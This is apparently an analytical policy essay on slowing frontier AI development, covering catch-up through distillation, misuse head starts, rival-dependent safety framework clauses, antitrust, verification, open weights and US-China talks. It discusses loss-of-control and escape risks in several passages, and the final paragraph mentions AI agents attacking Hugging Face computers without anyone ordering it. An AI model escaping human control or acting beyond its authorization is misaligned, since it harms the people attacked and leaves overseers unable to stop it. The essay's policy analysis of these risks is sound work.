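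The second row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. By the same method, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its researchers keep working during the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He had taken Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50, but after the second he changed the figure to 85. If there were six more generations of Claude, the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

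### How copying affects a one-sided slowdown

To illustrate with invented speeds, suppose the leading companies make one month of progress every month at full speed. Their followers keep pace six months behind, roughly the lag measured for open models in cybersecurity. The leaders then cut their speed by half.

If the followers are independent, they continue at full speed, gain half a month on the leaders every month, and catch up after 12 months. But some of their progress may come from the leaders, through distillation and shared ideas, and that part would slow down too. If half of their progress depends on the leaders, they fall to three-quarters of full speed, gain a quarter of a month every month, and catch up after 24 months.

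In general, let *G* be the gap in months, *v* the leaders' new speed as a fraction of full speed, and *s* the share of the followers' progress that depends on the leaders. Then

followers' speed = (1 − *s*) + *sv*

time to draw level = *G* / ((1 − *s*)(1 − *v*))

The last column of the table gives the delay to the frontier at the time the followers catch up. This delay is how far the world's best model is behind where it would otherwise have been.

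| Share that depends on the leaders | Followers' speed | Time to draw level | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12 months | 6 months |
| A quarter | 0.875 | 16 months | 8 months |
| Half | 0.75 | 24 months | 12 months |
| Three-quarters | 0.625 | 48 months | 24 months |
| All | 0.5 | Never | No limit |

The delay is *G*/(1 − *s*), so it doesn't depend on how sharply the leaders slow down. If the leaders stopped completely, independent followers would catch up in six months instead of 12, but the delay would still be six months. Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead is therefore correct if the followers are independent. If the followers borrow half of their progress from the leaders, the leaders can slow down by twice their lead.

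Limits on chips would also delay followers from catching up. If a shortage cut independent followers to three-quarters of full speed, they too would need 24 months to catch up, which helps explain why Amodei combines a slowdown with export controls. Anthropic has argued that the democracies' lead depends above all on computing power. Blocking distillation could also help. If it completely cut off the borrowed half of the followers' progress, they would move at half speed and stay six months behind.

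But followers might also speed up. Customers, investors and researchers could leave companies that had slowed down for ones that hadn't. If that made independent followers 1.25 times as fast as before, they would catch up in eight months.

### How to measure the borrowed share

A steady lag doesn't show how much the followers borrow. Followers who copied everything would stay a fixed distance behind, and so would independent followers who worked at the same speed as the leaders. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese rivals are closing the gap quickly through distillation. That doesn't settle the question either, because Anthropic is an interested party and uses the claim to argue for tighter export controls. If Anthropic is right, American companies also have more room to slow down than Amodei's rule suggests.

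The clearest evidence of how much followers depend on the leaders would come from a change in what the leaders supply. If the leaders halved their speed for six months, independent followers would narrow a six-month gap to three months, while followers who get half their progress from the leaders would narrow it only to 4.5 months. Researchers could distinguish these outcomes by measuring the gap to within a few weeks. Anthropic's six-week training delay is too short for such a test and involves only one of the leaders.

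Researchers could also compare skills that followers can copy with skills they can't. If leading companies kept a capability away from all customers and published nothing about it, any progress that followers made on it would be mostly their own. GLM-5.3's hacking skill is an imperfect example. Zhipu apparently developed it without distilling Claude Mythos Preview, which suggests that a fairly small share of the skill was borrowed, but Zhipu could have learned a lot from other American models and from knowing that Mythos was possible.

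Another test would be whether followers slow down soon after a successful crackdown on distillation. But the US government tightened access to chips in the same autumn as it acted against distillation, so the two effects will be hard to separate.

### Slowing down to prevent misuse

A slowdown stops protecting against misuse once somebody else supplies the capability, and it can even leave defenders worse off. For example, the leaders might be four months away from a dangerous hacking skill at full speed, while the followers would publish the weights of a model with that skill as soon as they had one.

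| | Leaders have the skill | Followers publish it | Head start for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | Month 4 | Month 10 | 6 months |
| Leaders at half speed, followers independent | Month 8 | Month 10 | 2 months |
| Leaders at half speed, half of followers' progress borrowed | Month 8 | About month 13 | About 5 months |

If the followers make progress independently, the slowdown doesn't delay the open model, but it shortens the time defenders have to find and fix flaws with a leading company's model before criminals have an equal one. If the followers borrow half their progress from the leader, the open model arrives about three months later, and defenders lose less than a month of their head start.

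The extra three months would help with preparations that don't need the new model, such as better backups. The slowdown also delays misusers who would have found a way around the leaders' safeguards. It doesn't affect models whose weights are already public.

### Slowing down to keep control

Amodei's main reasons for a slowdown concern loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and nobody can stop it. This danger is greatest in the most advanced systems, so copies of older models matter less. A criminal can still use last year's model to hack into a company, but if that model couldn't escape human control, another thousand copies probably couldn't either.

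If a follower overtakes the leaders, their slowdown no longer holds off the danger. Suppose systems become too capable to control safely at a level 12 months beyond today's best. Without a slowdown, the leaders reach that level in month 12. If they go at half speed and the followers are independent, the followers overtake them in month 12 and reach that level in month 18. The slowdown has gained six months, but the first company to build such a system is now one that never agreed to be careful.

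The leaders could avoid being overtaken by speeding up again when the followers got close. They would have used up their lead by then, and would have to hope they had learned enough in the meantime. If they had found better ways to control AI systems, they could publish them. Followers could copy a safety method as easily as any other idea, which would benefit the public, but they might not want to if it made their models slower or more expensive.

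How much time researchers need is disputed. Amodei hopes a year or two would make a large difference. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If a leader with a six-month lead slows down alone, it gains six months if its followers progress independently, and a year if they borrow half their progress from it. Even the year only just reaches the lower end of Amodei's estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also thinks much more caution is needed, but agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

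### Promises that depend on rivals

AI companies have built the argument about rivals into their safety frameworks, the published plans for which safeguards they will use as their models become more dangerous. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

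In its framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended some protections for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on what others did. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more dangerous models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. It kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it was in the lead and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

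There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If a rival's unprotected model is a good substitute, a company that keeps strict safeguards may lose customers without making anyone safer. It is also better for a company to state in advance when it would relax a rule than to make an absolute promise and quietly break it under pressure. If the company has to announce the change, governments at least learn that voluntary safeguards are failing.

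Critics can reply that these clauses help make the argument about leverage true. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of deciding to release a dangerous model without safeguards in a given year. If none of them reacts to the others, the expected number that do so is 0.5. If all five drop their safeguards as soon as one does, the chance that at least one starts is still 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, but the expected number rises to about two because the other four follow.

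OpenAI's conditions would slow this process, because OpenAI would have to stay more protective than the rival. But being slightly more protective than the weakest company in the industry would be a low standard. The company that wants to relax its rules also decides whether the rival's safeguards are inadequate, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. An outside evaluator could make that decision instead, and the exemption could end when the rival restored its safeguards.

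A clause of this kind is also easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control. If one company refuses a misuser, that person can switch to a rival's model. But each model that might escape control adds its own chance of disaster. If two systems each have an independent 5 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 10 per cent. A rival's carelessness is therefore no reason for a company to guard its own system less well.

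A developer that would like to slow down but fears being the only one can also promise to slow down if its main rivals do. It loses nothing if they refuse, and the promise takes away one of their excuses for not slowing down.

### Agreement among the leading companies

A coordinated slowdown is easiest when only a few companies are at the frontier. But a slowdown lets others catch up, so the longer it lasts, the more companies have to agree to it. Each additional company makes it more likely that at least one will decide to go ahead, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

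Competition law is another obstacle, because companies that agree among themselves to hold back a product may be breaking the law even if their motives are good. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

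A law that set the same limits for every American developer would avoid most of this difficulty, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. It would also partly answer Karpf, since elected politicians would set the pace. Amodei now asks for such a law, and he wants states to remain free to adopt stricter ones.

### Verification

A company that slows down needs to know that its rivals have done the same. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. They could see how a company trains its models and test the finished product. They could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, although the company could remove some details for security, legal and commercial reasons.

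Evaluators would still need something definite to check. Lifland doubts that safety checkpoints can work yet, because experts can't reliably judge how risky a model is, and every decision to block one would be contested. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips, but a company might get around the limit by making its research more efficient or by recording it as something else. A law could combine safety checkpoints with a limit on computing power, using the limit as a backstop when evaluators disagree.

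Checking another country's compliance is harder. The nuclear arms treaties of the 1970s relied partly on satellites, which could count missile silos. A satellite can find a large data centre, but its images can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. One expert thought an AI slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than those treaties, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

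### Open release during a slowdown

Any agreement would also have to cover the publication of weights. If a participating company published a model close to the frontier, a company outside the agreement could download it and close a six-month gap in a day. It could then take the lead with further progress of its own. Participants could still publish older models, which would help outsiders much less.

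As frontier development slows, though, restricting open release to older models becomes a weaker safeguard. Suppose a rule lets companies publish any model six months behind the best. At half speed, those weights would be only three months of normal progress behind. The limit should therefore depend on what a model can do. Amodei's July proposal to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, would fit an agreement with this kind of limit. Without Chinese developers, however, it would cover few of the best open models.

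### China's participation

Amodei sets out four possible agreements with China, which Parekh summarises from the most to the least achievable.

| Agreement | Amodei's assessment |
|---|---|
| Ban on using AI to make biological weapons | Feasible |
| Testing before release, through a global standards body | Hard to enforce |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the arms treaties | Barely possible |
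| Full pause | Unlikely soon |

Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to use the threat of throttling to bargain for a deal that slows both countries. Amodei's wish for the largest possible lead makes such a deal harder to offer. Bauschard adds that a very large American lead might frighten China into acting while it still could, for example against Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

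Lifland would start with a pause in American AI research, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and would resume as slowly as possible if negotiations failed. In the illustration above, the leaders would lose half of their six-month lead over independent followers during a three-month pause. That may be worth it for a real chance of an agreement, but American companies could not give up that much of their lead many times.

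The two governments have at least begun to talk. After Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Amodei welcomed both steps. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI under human control, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

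None of these announcements limits how fast either country develops AI, but the incident channel could still be useful. If American agents attacked Chinese computers the way OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack, and the two governments could work together to shut the agents down.
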